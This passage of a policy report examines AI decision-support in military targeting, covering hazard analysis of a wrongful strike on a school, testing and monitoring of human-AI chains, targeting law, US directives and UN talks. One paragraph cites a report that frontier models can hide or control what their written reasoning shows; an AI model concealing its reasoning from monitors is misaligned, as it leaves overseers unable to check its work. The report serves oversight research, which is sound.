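But two advisers who read the same record can make the same mistake, and both would probably have said "yes" based on the old Minab label. The policy adviser provides a partial safeguard against factual error only if the role includes finding out who lives and works around the site. The role also requires another qualified person on every shift, and a policy adviser under political pressure might argue for more strikes.

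The Cove offers a script for the legal side. The legal officer would ask:

1. whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on evidence the force holds independently of the AI;
2. whether the proportionality judgment holds against the collateral damage estimate;
3. where the recommendation's data came from;
4. whether Australia's own rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever the ally's rules are;
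5. what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.

The first question is the most valuable because the honest answer will sometimes be "we hold nothing independent". In the 90-second scenario, the legal officer has only 30 seconds to advise, or six seconds per question. Nobody can establish the source of an ally's data that quickly, so the answers have to be on the screen before the clock starts. The fifth question helps bring out doubts, and if the commander has an answer to it, taking the ten seconds is usually sensible.

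### Tracing one bad approval with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, offers a systematic way to work out which of these measures a particular targeting cell needs. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which somebody gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, often for reasons that seem good at the time. Older methods mostly look for parts that can break, so they may miss the hazards in a case like Minab, where arguably nothing broke.

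The analysis has four steps. The first is to name the losses to prevent and the hazard that leads to them. Here the loss is the death of civilians, and the hazard is a weapon aimed at a civilian site. The second is to draw the control structure, which shows who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. For a planned strike, the commander directs the targeting staff and the firing unit, while imagery, database entries, analysts' notes and damage assessments flow back up.

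In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA's four prompts cover commands that are missing when needed, given when dangerous, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and left in force too long or stopped too soon. For a site whose use has changed, the central unsafe action is "the commander approves the strike". Analysts can also use the prompts to find less obvious problems, such as nobody ordering a hold after a doubt arises, an approval that comes before the imagery refresh, or an old approval that remains valid on a morning when parents are collecting their children.

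In the fourth step, analysts work out why a reasonable person would do this. The commander acts on a mental picture of the site, which STPA calls a process model. In this case, the commander believes the site is a naval base. For each way that belief could go uncorrected, the analysts add a design requirement.

| Why the commander still believes it is a base | What the design has to ensure |
| --- | --- |
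| Nobody has compared the site with older images | The nomination stops when its evidence expires, and comparison is automatic |
| An analyst noticed the change but recorded it in another tool | A doubt entered in any tool reaches the target's record and holds it |
| The same warning appears on hundreds of targets | Someone has to answer each warning separately |
| The lawyer and the damage estimate both use the old label | At least one check starts from imagery without the label |
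| The use changed after approval | Approval lapses, and someone looks again shortly before launch |

Every row in the table except the last matches something reported about Minab. The table also shows why no single fix would have been enough. An expiry date alone would have led to a new image, but the reviewer might still not have asked what the building was for.

The US Missile Defense Agency used an early form of STPA to look for ways its interceptors might launch by accident, and Leveson has written that the analysis turned up enough of them to delay deployment by six months. This result is encouraging, but missile defence has a clearer control structure than a headquarters where people also settle things by phone. STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot be used to rank the five rows. It also depends on honest information about how people work, because analysts who draw the control structure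 from the manual will miss the shortcuts that everybody uses.

### When there is no time

All these measures take time, and delay can also kill people. A launcher that drives away from the farm may fire on a town that evening. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues more broadly in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that targeting procedures built for counter-insurgency are unlikely to suit the pace and scale of a war with a country like China.

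At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The ICRC notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, citing a US Army guide on the subject. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory, and that the war with Iran has not shown the two to be the same.

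Whether a delay is worth it depends on what the force loses by waiting an hour to decide and how many civilians could be at the target if the record is wrong.

| | Few civilians could be there | Many civilians could be there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attack is arriving | Automatic fire within preset limits, with a person able to halt it | The same, with tighter limits on area and target type |
| The target may leave within the hour | One reviewer with live video | A second check from different evidence, or no strike |
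| The target can wait | Expiry date and two reviewers | Every measure, including policy advice and a last look before launch |

The truck belongs in the middle row, and the farmhouse puts it in the right-hand column until someone establishes who is inside. A force that follows this table will sometimes let a real launcher escape, and it should admit that when it adopts the rule. Deptula's objection applies most strongly to this row, since a war between large powers could produce thousands of such targets a day. But many would be ships at sea or vehicles on a front line that civilians have left, where one reviewer with a live picture is enough.

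Sorting by possible harm can fail when the harm estimate relies on an outdated record. An estimate of collateral damage based on the old Minab record would have put the school in the left-hand column and reduced the checks. The estimate has to come from a separate source, such as the density of the surrounding town or observed daily movement. The real-time mapping of civilians that Allam describes in the cancelled US programme would have supplied this information.

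Existing proposals sort decisions differently. The Cove proposes a published matrix of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI, with 45 cells for the armed forces to fill in. Civilian harm is not one of the dimensions. The Senate's 2026 defence bill would place AI systems in two tiers of risk, according to Just Security. But officers can use the same system to strike a tank in a desert or a building beside a market, so the system's tier is a poor guide to how much review either strike needs.

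Commanders may also mistake a deadline set by their own operations for one set by the enemy. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an AI that highlights one building on a screen full of structures when the aircraft has only minutes of fuel left. The building will still be there when the next aircraft arrives, so the urgency comes only from the lack of fuel. An armed force could check how often this happens by counting how many of the targets its officers marked as urgent were buildings.

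## How can the whole chain be tested and monitored?

The safeguards around a decision point can each pass a test and still fail together. Suppose the detector labels the truck at the farm "possible launcher", as its developers intended. The display has room for only one word, so it shows "launcher". A reviewer with half a minute compares the picture with that word and approves the nomination. Separate tests of the detector, the display and the reviewer would find little wrong. A realistic test has to include the data, model, display, reviewer and weapon together, at the speed of a real operation.

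*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) says that military testing has concentrated on equipment performance and reliability and neglected how the equipment works with its operators. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, engineers might retune a detector to find 95% of launchers instead of 90%. If the change also triples the false alerts, reviewers have little more than a third as much time for each alert, and the chain as a whole may perform worse.

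The Pentagon's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate a model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it, and to keep testing after the system enters service. But as issued, the manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it does not cover the language models that summarise records and draft plans in Maven.

### From stored pictures to live exercises

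*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), distinguishes four kinds of test. They cover the model, the model inside a larger system, how well it helps people understand a situation and make decisions, and how well it performs on realistic missions against realistic adversaries. This suggests four stages of testing for a targeting cell.

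| Stage | What takes part | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | Model and stored pictures | Which objects the model confuses | Whether anyone would notice |
| Integration | Model, platform, databases and live feeds | Lost caveats, copied reports, stale records | How people react |
| Simulation | The platform and its real staff, with invented targets | Errors that people miss under time pressure | Problems the designers did not imagine |
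| Live exercise | Staff, sensors, firing units and practice targets | Failed radio links, slow aborts, ambiguous orders | Rare errors, because there are few runs |

For laboratory testing, the manual requires a set of test data that developers never see, since they could otherwise tune the model to the test. The set must include examples unlike the training data. For the truck, the set should also contain farm vehicles in realistic numbers, because most of the false alarms won't show up if half the examples are launchers.

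Simulation can put a crew under pressure that no exercise could safely create. The *2023 Annual Report* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes how testers fed simulated targets into live Patriot batteries so that real operators faced the conditions of a full-scale conflict. A similar test could include a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed, as in 2003. The office's *2024 Annual Report* describes a simulator that exposed F-35 pilots to denser threats than testers could arrange in open-air tests.

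Simulations are more trustworthy for radar echoes, which follow known physics, than for the movements of frightened civilians after a first strike. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated. If everyone in a simulated village stayed indoors, almost any targeting cell would look careful.

A live exercise can expose simpler failures, such as one in 2003 when an officer said "bring your launchers to ready" and a battery fired. It is far better to discover such a failure with a practice target. But each run is slow and expensive, and proving that an error is rare takes a great many runs.

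### Three thousand trials

Suppose that the chain fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the real rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%, which gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
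| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not a very strict standard. CSIS counted more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, so this rate would mean about one wrongful strike that day. Stanley (2026) told Congress that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the campaign's first weeks, which would mean about 13 wrongful strikes.

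Showing even this much for the whole chain takes a long time. If each trial occupies a targeting cell for half an hour, 3,000 trials take 1,500 hours, or 188 eight-hour days. A model alone can process 3,000 pictures in minutes. This is probably one reason forces know most about the model, which is the quickest part to test.

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one flight over one truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The result applies only to conditions like those tested. If testers divide 3,000 clean trials equally among ten kinds of terrain, they can claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for that mix. If the next war is fought entirely in jungle, only the 300 jungle trials count, and these support a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 100. An enemy will also look for conditions that nobody tested.

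### When the model changes

In principle, the trials have to start over with each new version of the model, but nobody can run 3,000 full trials on a detector that contractors retrained overnight, as they did for Ukraine, or on each language model the Pentagon tried as a replacement for Claude.

A workable compromise is to run the old and new versions of the model on the same stored cases and examine every disagreement. If they differ on 2% of 100,000 cases, analysts have 2,000 to examine. This finds errors that the new version has introduced but not those that both versions make. A smaller test with the usual reviewers should follow, because they may accept a more fluent model's outputs more often even if it is no more accurate. Until both tests are finished, the force can keep the old version running, provided its contract stops the supplier from changing the model without notice.

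### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

Once a system is in use, a force can test its reviewers by adding to the real queue a few nominations it knows are wrong. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A planted nomination might show a clinic with an outdated military label, or a launcher whose three supporting reports all come from one sighting. The planted errors should vary, because a reviewer who always notices a tree labelled as a soldier may still miss an outdated record.

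Someone could fire at a planted test target by mistake. To prevent this, the link that carries fire orders should reject any target with a hidden test mark. As a second safeguard, the target's stored coordinates, unlike those shown on screen, could point to empty sea. When a reviewer approves a test target, the software can immediately reveal that it was a test, which also gives the reviewer practice with the system's errors.

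At the Iran campaign's pace of about 425 targets a day, planting ten bad nominations a day would add a little over 2% to the reviewers' work. If they refused 80 of the 100 planted over ten days, their true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to tell a careful cell from one that approves everything. Supervisors also have to count the good nominations refused, since a cell that refused everything would catch every planted one.

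Planted errors also make it possible to estimate how often the chain fails from hundreds of cases instead of thousands. Suppose a thorough audit of a few hundred real nominations finds that 1 in 100 is wrong, and reviewers miss 20% of planted errors. Then about 1 nomination in 500 is wrong and gets through. This estimate holds only if the planted errors resemble the real ones, and testers can't plant kinds of mistakes they haven't thought of.

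### Records that an investigator can replay

After a wrongful strike, an investigator needs to reconstruct what each person saw at the moment of decision. For the truck, the system must save the video frames, the detector's version and score, the map layers the analyst had turned on, every warning on the screen, and a record of who clicked what and when. It must also save the exact text of any AI summary, because a language model may answer the same question differently the second time, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model by then.

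If Central Command kept such records, they could settle several open questions about Minab, including who dismissed the alerts about old data and whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images.

Supervisors can also use the records before anything goes wrong, by tracking how many nominations reviewers refuse, how long they take and how often they open the original video. If the refusal rate falls from 8% to 1% in a month, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Supervisors can find out which by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

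A record of what was on a person's screen does not show what they noticed. An AI agent's written reasoning may not be a reliable record of how it reached its output either. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

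### Why damage assessment is a weak check

Battle damage assessment, in which analysts look at what the weapon did, works well for establishing whether the weapon hit its aimpoint but much less well for establishing whether the target was valid. The analysts often start from the same record that led to the strike. If that record describes three people at the farm as a launcher crew, the assessment will probably list three enemy dead. A force that presumes adult men near a target to be fighters will seldom count a dead civilian man as a civilian.

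Suppose 100 strikes all hit their aimpoints, but ten of the targets were invalid. If analysts working from the original records recognise only one of the ten, the official error rate is 1%, although the true rate is 10%. If engineers then use the other nine as confirmed examples in training, the next model learns to classify similar targets as valid.

Better evidence comes from people who never saw the target record, such as relatives, hospital staff and local reporters. Airwars took months to make such checks for Minab alone, so no force could make them for every strike, but a force could make them for a random sample of 300. If investigators found no invalid target in the sample, the force could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 strike in 100 had hit one. A force that investigates only the strikes that draw complaints can't make that calculation, because it doesn't know how many mistakes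 went unreported.

### When to suspend use

Monitoring changes little unless somebody has to act on the results. One question on CDAO's checklist for development teams is whether they have clear indicators for retiring a capability. Targeting cells need similar indicators for suspending the software at short notice, and commanders should agree on them before an operation, when nobody is waiting for targets. The indicators might include a confirmed strike on a protected place, a move to untested terrain, or a rise in the number of planted errors that reviewers approve.

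Triggers based on a handful of cases will often go off by chance. A cell that catches 80% of planted errors on average, and is tested on ten a day, will catch six or fewer on about 12% of days. If that result suspended the software, a good cell would stop work about once every eight days. If the software is suspended only when reviewers catch fewer than 35 out of 50 over five days, false alarms fall to about 3% of those periods, but a real decline takes longer to detect.

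Commanders will also resist suspension if it means they have to stop fighting. In 2003 the Air Force's restriction on Patriot effectively took it out of combat. A narrower order might stop the software from nominating buildings but let it keep nominating ships at sea, or let it find objects while analysts label them. Analysts can do that only if they still practise labelling objects without its help. The person who decides on suspension should be outside the command that needs the targets, since the senior commanders who bypassed the warnings before Minab were under pressure to supply targets.

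### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A force still has to decide whether all this evidence justifies using the system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) similarly treats testing all operating conditions as impossible and relies on arguments, evidence and continued monitoring to justify confidence in a system.

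For the truck, the main claim might be that on this stretch of the front, outside towns and in summer, fewer than 1 in 500 vehicle nominations will be wrong and get through. That claim would depend on several smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1 nomination in 100 is wrong | Audit of a random sample | Snow, new decoys or a new model version |
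| Reviewers catch at least 80% of the wrong ones | Planted errors at operational speed | More nominations per shift |
| A late doubt stops the weapon | Live trials of the abort order | Jamming |
| Someone acts when these claims stop being true | Suspension triggers and a named official | Commanders who override the official |

A critic can challenge this argument one row at a time. The case for summer also no longer applies once snow falls.

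A weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, written by people who already assumed the aircraft was safe. The main protection against this bias is an independent reader with the power to reject the safety case.

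### What the Pentagon's buying rules require

A US program office can do most of this if it chooses to, but the rules require only some of it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traces a hypothetical targeting system through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The system combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. The paper also traces a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps, to separate problems specific to AI from general ones.

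One assessment rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. It rated only testing as explicit, because of supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) that a program office might overlook. It rated human oversight, data governance, maintenance after fielding, and cybersecurity and traceability as partial. Pentagon policy already calls for accountability and a human ability to override. But the pathway doesn't require an oversight plan, or a review before development starts to confirm that an operator will be able to override the system.

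The other gaps affect retesting and investigation. The pathway sets no clear triggers for retraining a model whose performance has declined, and Lugo and Davis warn that teams may treat a major model change as an ordinary software update. The pathway also does not clearly require a record that links each release to its data and model weights. Without that record, an investigator might be unable to tell whether a wrong nomination came from poisoned data, a compromised model or a software exploit.

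One person assigned the ratings, and the study examined documents instead of real programs. "Partial" therefore means that human oversight depends heavily on the knowledge and priorities of each program office, not that a real targeting system lacks it. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate AI branch of the pathway, with required plans for monitoring, rollback and renewed approval.

Maven may face stricter requirements now that it is a program of record. The March memo that made the change said it would enable rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance, according to Bloomberg (2026). Outsiders have few ways to check. The Pentagon's inspector general has evaluated part of the program, but the report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (Department of War OIG), is classified, including its one recommendation.

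### The test office after the cuts

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be the natural independent reviewer of a safety case. The director's office (DOT&E) produced the Patriot and F-35 reports. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian positions cut from 126 to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports 45 positions by January 2026.

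The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because of completed tests, cancellations and mergers. The remaining staff told the auditors they each had more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and for about two months they lost access to central test data. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies and oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons.

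The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year. GAO agrees that some processes became more streamlined, but it also found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. It found no confirmed case of this, though having fewer people looking would also make a case harder to confirm.

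The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI is also understaffed. According to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), the office had filled three of its ten positions in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April.

Congress has tried to reverse some of this. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two Democratic lawmakers note that the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the test office to do its job. They also ask why the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Terrill (2026) confirms in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all its public reports, which would include those on the Patriot and F-35 simulations.

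## What do law and policy require of the people in the chain?

Most of the safeguards described so far are optional, but the law of armed conflict sets a minimum that a force cannot drop. The main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran, the three main parties to the 2026 war, have not ratified it, so the treaty itself did not bind them. Customary law, which binds every state, contains much the same duties to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and verify targets before striking.

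### Who has to verify, and who has to stop

Article 57 of the protocol places the duties of precaution and proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do everything feasible to verify the target. For the truck at the farm, these duties fall on the staff officers who prepare the strike and the commander who approves it. An analyst who only confirms the label might not be planning or deciding upon the attack. The commander can delegate the checking to that analyst but still has the duty to verify the target.

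The article also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This duty extends further along the chain, to an aircrew or a drone operator. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty applies only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. On that reading, a ship's crew that fires at coordinates without seeing the target has little responsibility under this rule, and nobody has the duty once a jammer cuts the link to a drone.

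Under other articles, attackers must presume in cases of doubt that a house or school is not being put to military use and that a person is a civilian. The protocol does not define doubt as a percentage. An alert with a 15% chance of being right plainly leaves doubt, but lawyers could argue about one with a 77% chance. Britain declared that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. The United States long rejected such a presumption, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

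These rules only help if the doubt reaches the person who decides. If a summary has changed "possible launcher" to "launcher", the commander doesn't know there is any doubt to resolve in the farmer's favour, and may attack a load of pipe while still complying with the rule.

### What is feasible when software can check more?

States commonly define a feasible precaution as one that is practicable in the circumstances at the time, given both humanitarian and military considerations, so the standard depends on what a force can do. In 1999, comparing a thousand planned targets with current maps and old photographs would have taken a large staff weeks. If a force in 2026 has software that does this overnight, it can hardly call the comparison impracticable.

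A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view in 2000, when it reviewed NATO's bombing campaign. It wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. But it left commanders some discretion over which resources to use. For example, the law does not specify which of two doubtful targets a force should check if it has only one spare surveillance drone.

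The law is less clear on whether a force has to acquire better tools. Most lawyers think a state is not obliged to buy precision weapons, only to use the ones it has where feasible, and the same reasoning would apply to verification software. This gives forces an incentive not to buy such software, since they would have less to answer for without it. The incentive is probably weak, because the platforms that speed up nominations can usually run the comparison too.

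Lack of time is a flawed defence for brief checks, because Article 57 applies to each attack and a commander can choose to attack fewer targets. A commander with 400 nominations and one hour might say that only nine seconds of checking per target was feasible, but could have attacked ten targets instead of 400.

### Reviewing the weapon beforehand

Article 36 applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, "means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own policy. Reviewers can find that a munition is lawful on an empty stretch of front and unlawful over a town, but their review does not establish that any particular strike is lawful.

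This duty is hard to apply to software because, unlike a shell, software can change after it passes review. Engineers may retrain a drone's detector overnight, for example. It is sensible to read the article as requiring a new review when a change alters what the weapon attacks or how reliably it does so, but its text does not include this rule.

States also disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. A platform that ranks targets injures nobody by itself, which suggests that it is not a weapon. But a force that chooses its targets from a machine-made list is arguably using a new method of warfare. The second view fits the article's purpose better, because the software can have more influence than the choice of missile on who is attacked.

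### Directive 3000.09

The United States has a more detailed policy on weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each engagement, although people often read it that way. Commanders and operators can exercise judgment by choosing the area, the target type and the time limit before launch.

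The directive's other requirements are more concrete. Realistic testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for further input. The display must show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. The directive also calls for monitoring, so that a change in the weapon's design or surroundings leads to new tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon test office that lost most of its civilian positions in 2025, is responsible for much of the oversight of that testing.

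Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. A substantially modified version needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, targets or intended operating environment take it outside what the officials approved. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

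| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform that nominates the truck to an officer | No | No |
| Drone that follows a truck its pilot selected | Yes | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against a missile salvo | Yes | No |
| Munition that searches a road for launchers | Yes | Yes, twice |

The first row follows from an exclusion in the directive, which does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Software such as Maven is excluded because it applies no force, presumably on the reasoning that a person makes the decision and is already bound by the ordinary rules on targeting. This division was reasonable in 2012, when the Pentagon issued the first version, but it looks weaker now that one platform can influence a thousand strikes in a day. The directive requires six signatures for a munition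 that might hit one wrong truck, but none for software that proposes targets to a whole command.

Some existing rules do cover decision support. The ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 cover all its AI and call for systems that people can trace, test and switch off. Its joint targeting manual and its rules on AI testing also apply. But these are general principles and scattered procedures, and none of them requires a named senior official to accept the risk of a targeting platform before commanders rely on it.

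Congress has begun monitoring how the Pentagon applies the directive. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive to the defence committees, with the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the act also called for a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon already uses. That framework could cover the models inside decision-support software, though assessing a model is a smaller task than approving how a headquarters uses it.

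Lawmakers were still using the 2023 version as their reference point in mid-2026. A draft from a House Armed Services subcommittee included a section whose title described an update to policy on "autonomous and artificial intelligence-enabled systems". If an update covers AI-enabled systems that are not weapons, it could close the gap without a new law.

### The 2027 defence act

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Its draft of the annual defence act would have put the directive's phrase about human judgment, and its review process, into law. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes it, the draft would also have required systems to:

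- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or end an action;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

A separate provision would have created a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may be the most useful part, because they are much more common than wrongful strikes and little record now exists of analysts catching bad target nominations.

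Of the four conditions for real oversight, the draft is strongest on the authority to stop a system. Monitoring data help a little with information, but nothing in the list gives a reviewer evidence from outside the machine or a minimum time to look at it. In the same text, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

The draft also refers to "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, trace to Senator Mark Kelly. A person can be responsible for a decision without having exercised judgment in making it. For example, an officer who approves eighty nominations without reading them is still responsible for all eighty.

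Most of the committee's language came from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text. Other Democrats had offered their own versions that month, including Adam Schiff's bill on design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026).

House and Senate negotiators then produced a compromise bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. It authorises $1.141 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). The bill's title on research and testing includes sections on the availability of DOT&E's annual reports, a repository for test and evaluation,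 and an alternative testing route for some programs. The first section seems to be a response to the removal of the office's public reports.

When the compromise was released, both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. Negotiators often rewrite or drop provisions that a committee has approved, so the June rules on human judgment are best treated as a Senate committee's proposal, not as duties that already bind anyone in the chain.

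### Britain, China and Israel

British policy uses a similar phrase to the American one but covers more systems. In its 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like "appropriate levels", this phrase doesn't specify how much involvement is required. But the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to AI across defence, not just in weapons, and requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for it, so an investigator looking into a platform like Maven would at least have someone to question.

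China has told the UN that it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a 2018 paper it listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A munition that an operator could abort would fall outside that definition, even if nobody ever aborted it. China's internal targeting rules are not public.

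Israel has opposed a new treaty and argues that existing law is enough. In response to the 2024 reports about Lavender, its military said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. As written, this rule is stricter than anything in the American directive because it covers decision support and requires an independent check. Abraham's sources said officers did not make such checks, so the dispute is about whether the military followed its rule.

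### The UN talks

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter account openly critical of the result, describes how the wording weakened over the last two days. By Thursday evening the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument,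 including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia would not accept that either, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The conference gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

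Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments wrote the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions that way, and both changed what many armies buy. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither, and they are among the states whose use of autonomy matters most. A treaty without them could still set a standard that their allies and suppliers have to meet.

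Even a strong CCW protocol might do little for most of the truck's journey through the chain, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons. UN members discussed military AI more broadly, including decision support, in separate informal exchanges in June 2026, where they could compare positions but not adopt rules. The international process is therefore least developed for decision-support software, which now shapes the most strikes.

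### Nuclear weapons

States have made their strongest commitments to human control on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to use them, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep that control. Russia has made no comparable commitment. The Senate committee's draft would have barred AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not include a ban on using AI to pick nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The difference between launching and picking targets resembles the one between weapons and decision support, since a president who makes the final choice may still choose from options that software has prepared.

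### The Anthropic dispute

If law and policy contain few rules on what AI models may do in targeting, a supplier can try to set limits in its contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its January 2026 AI strategy had called for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts generally.

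The talks failed, and in February President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation goes well beyond ending a contract because it also restricts defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

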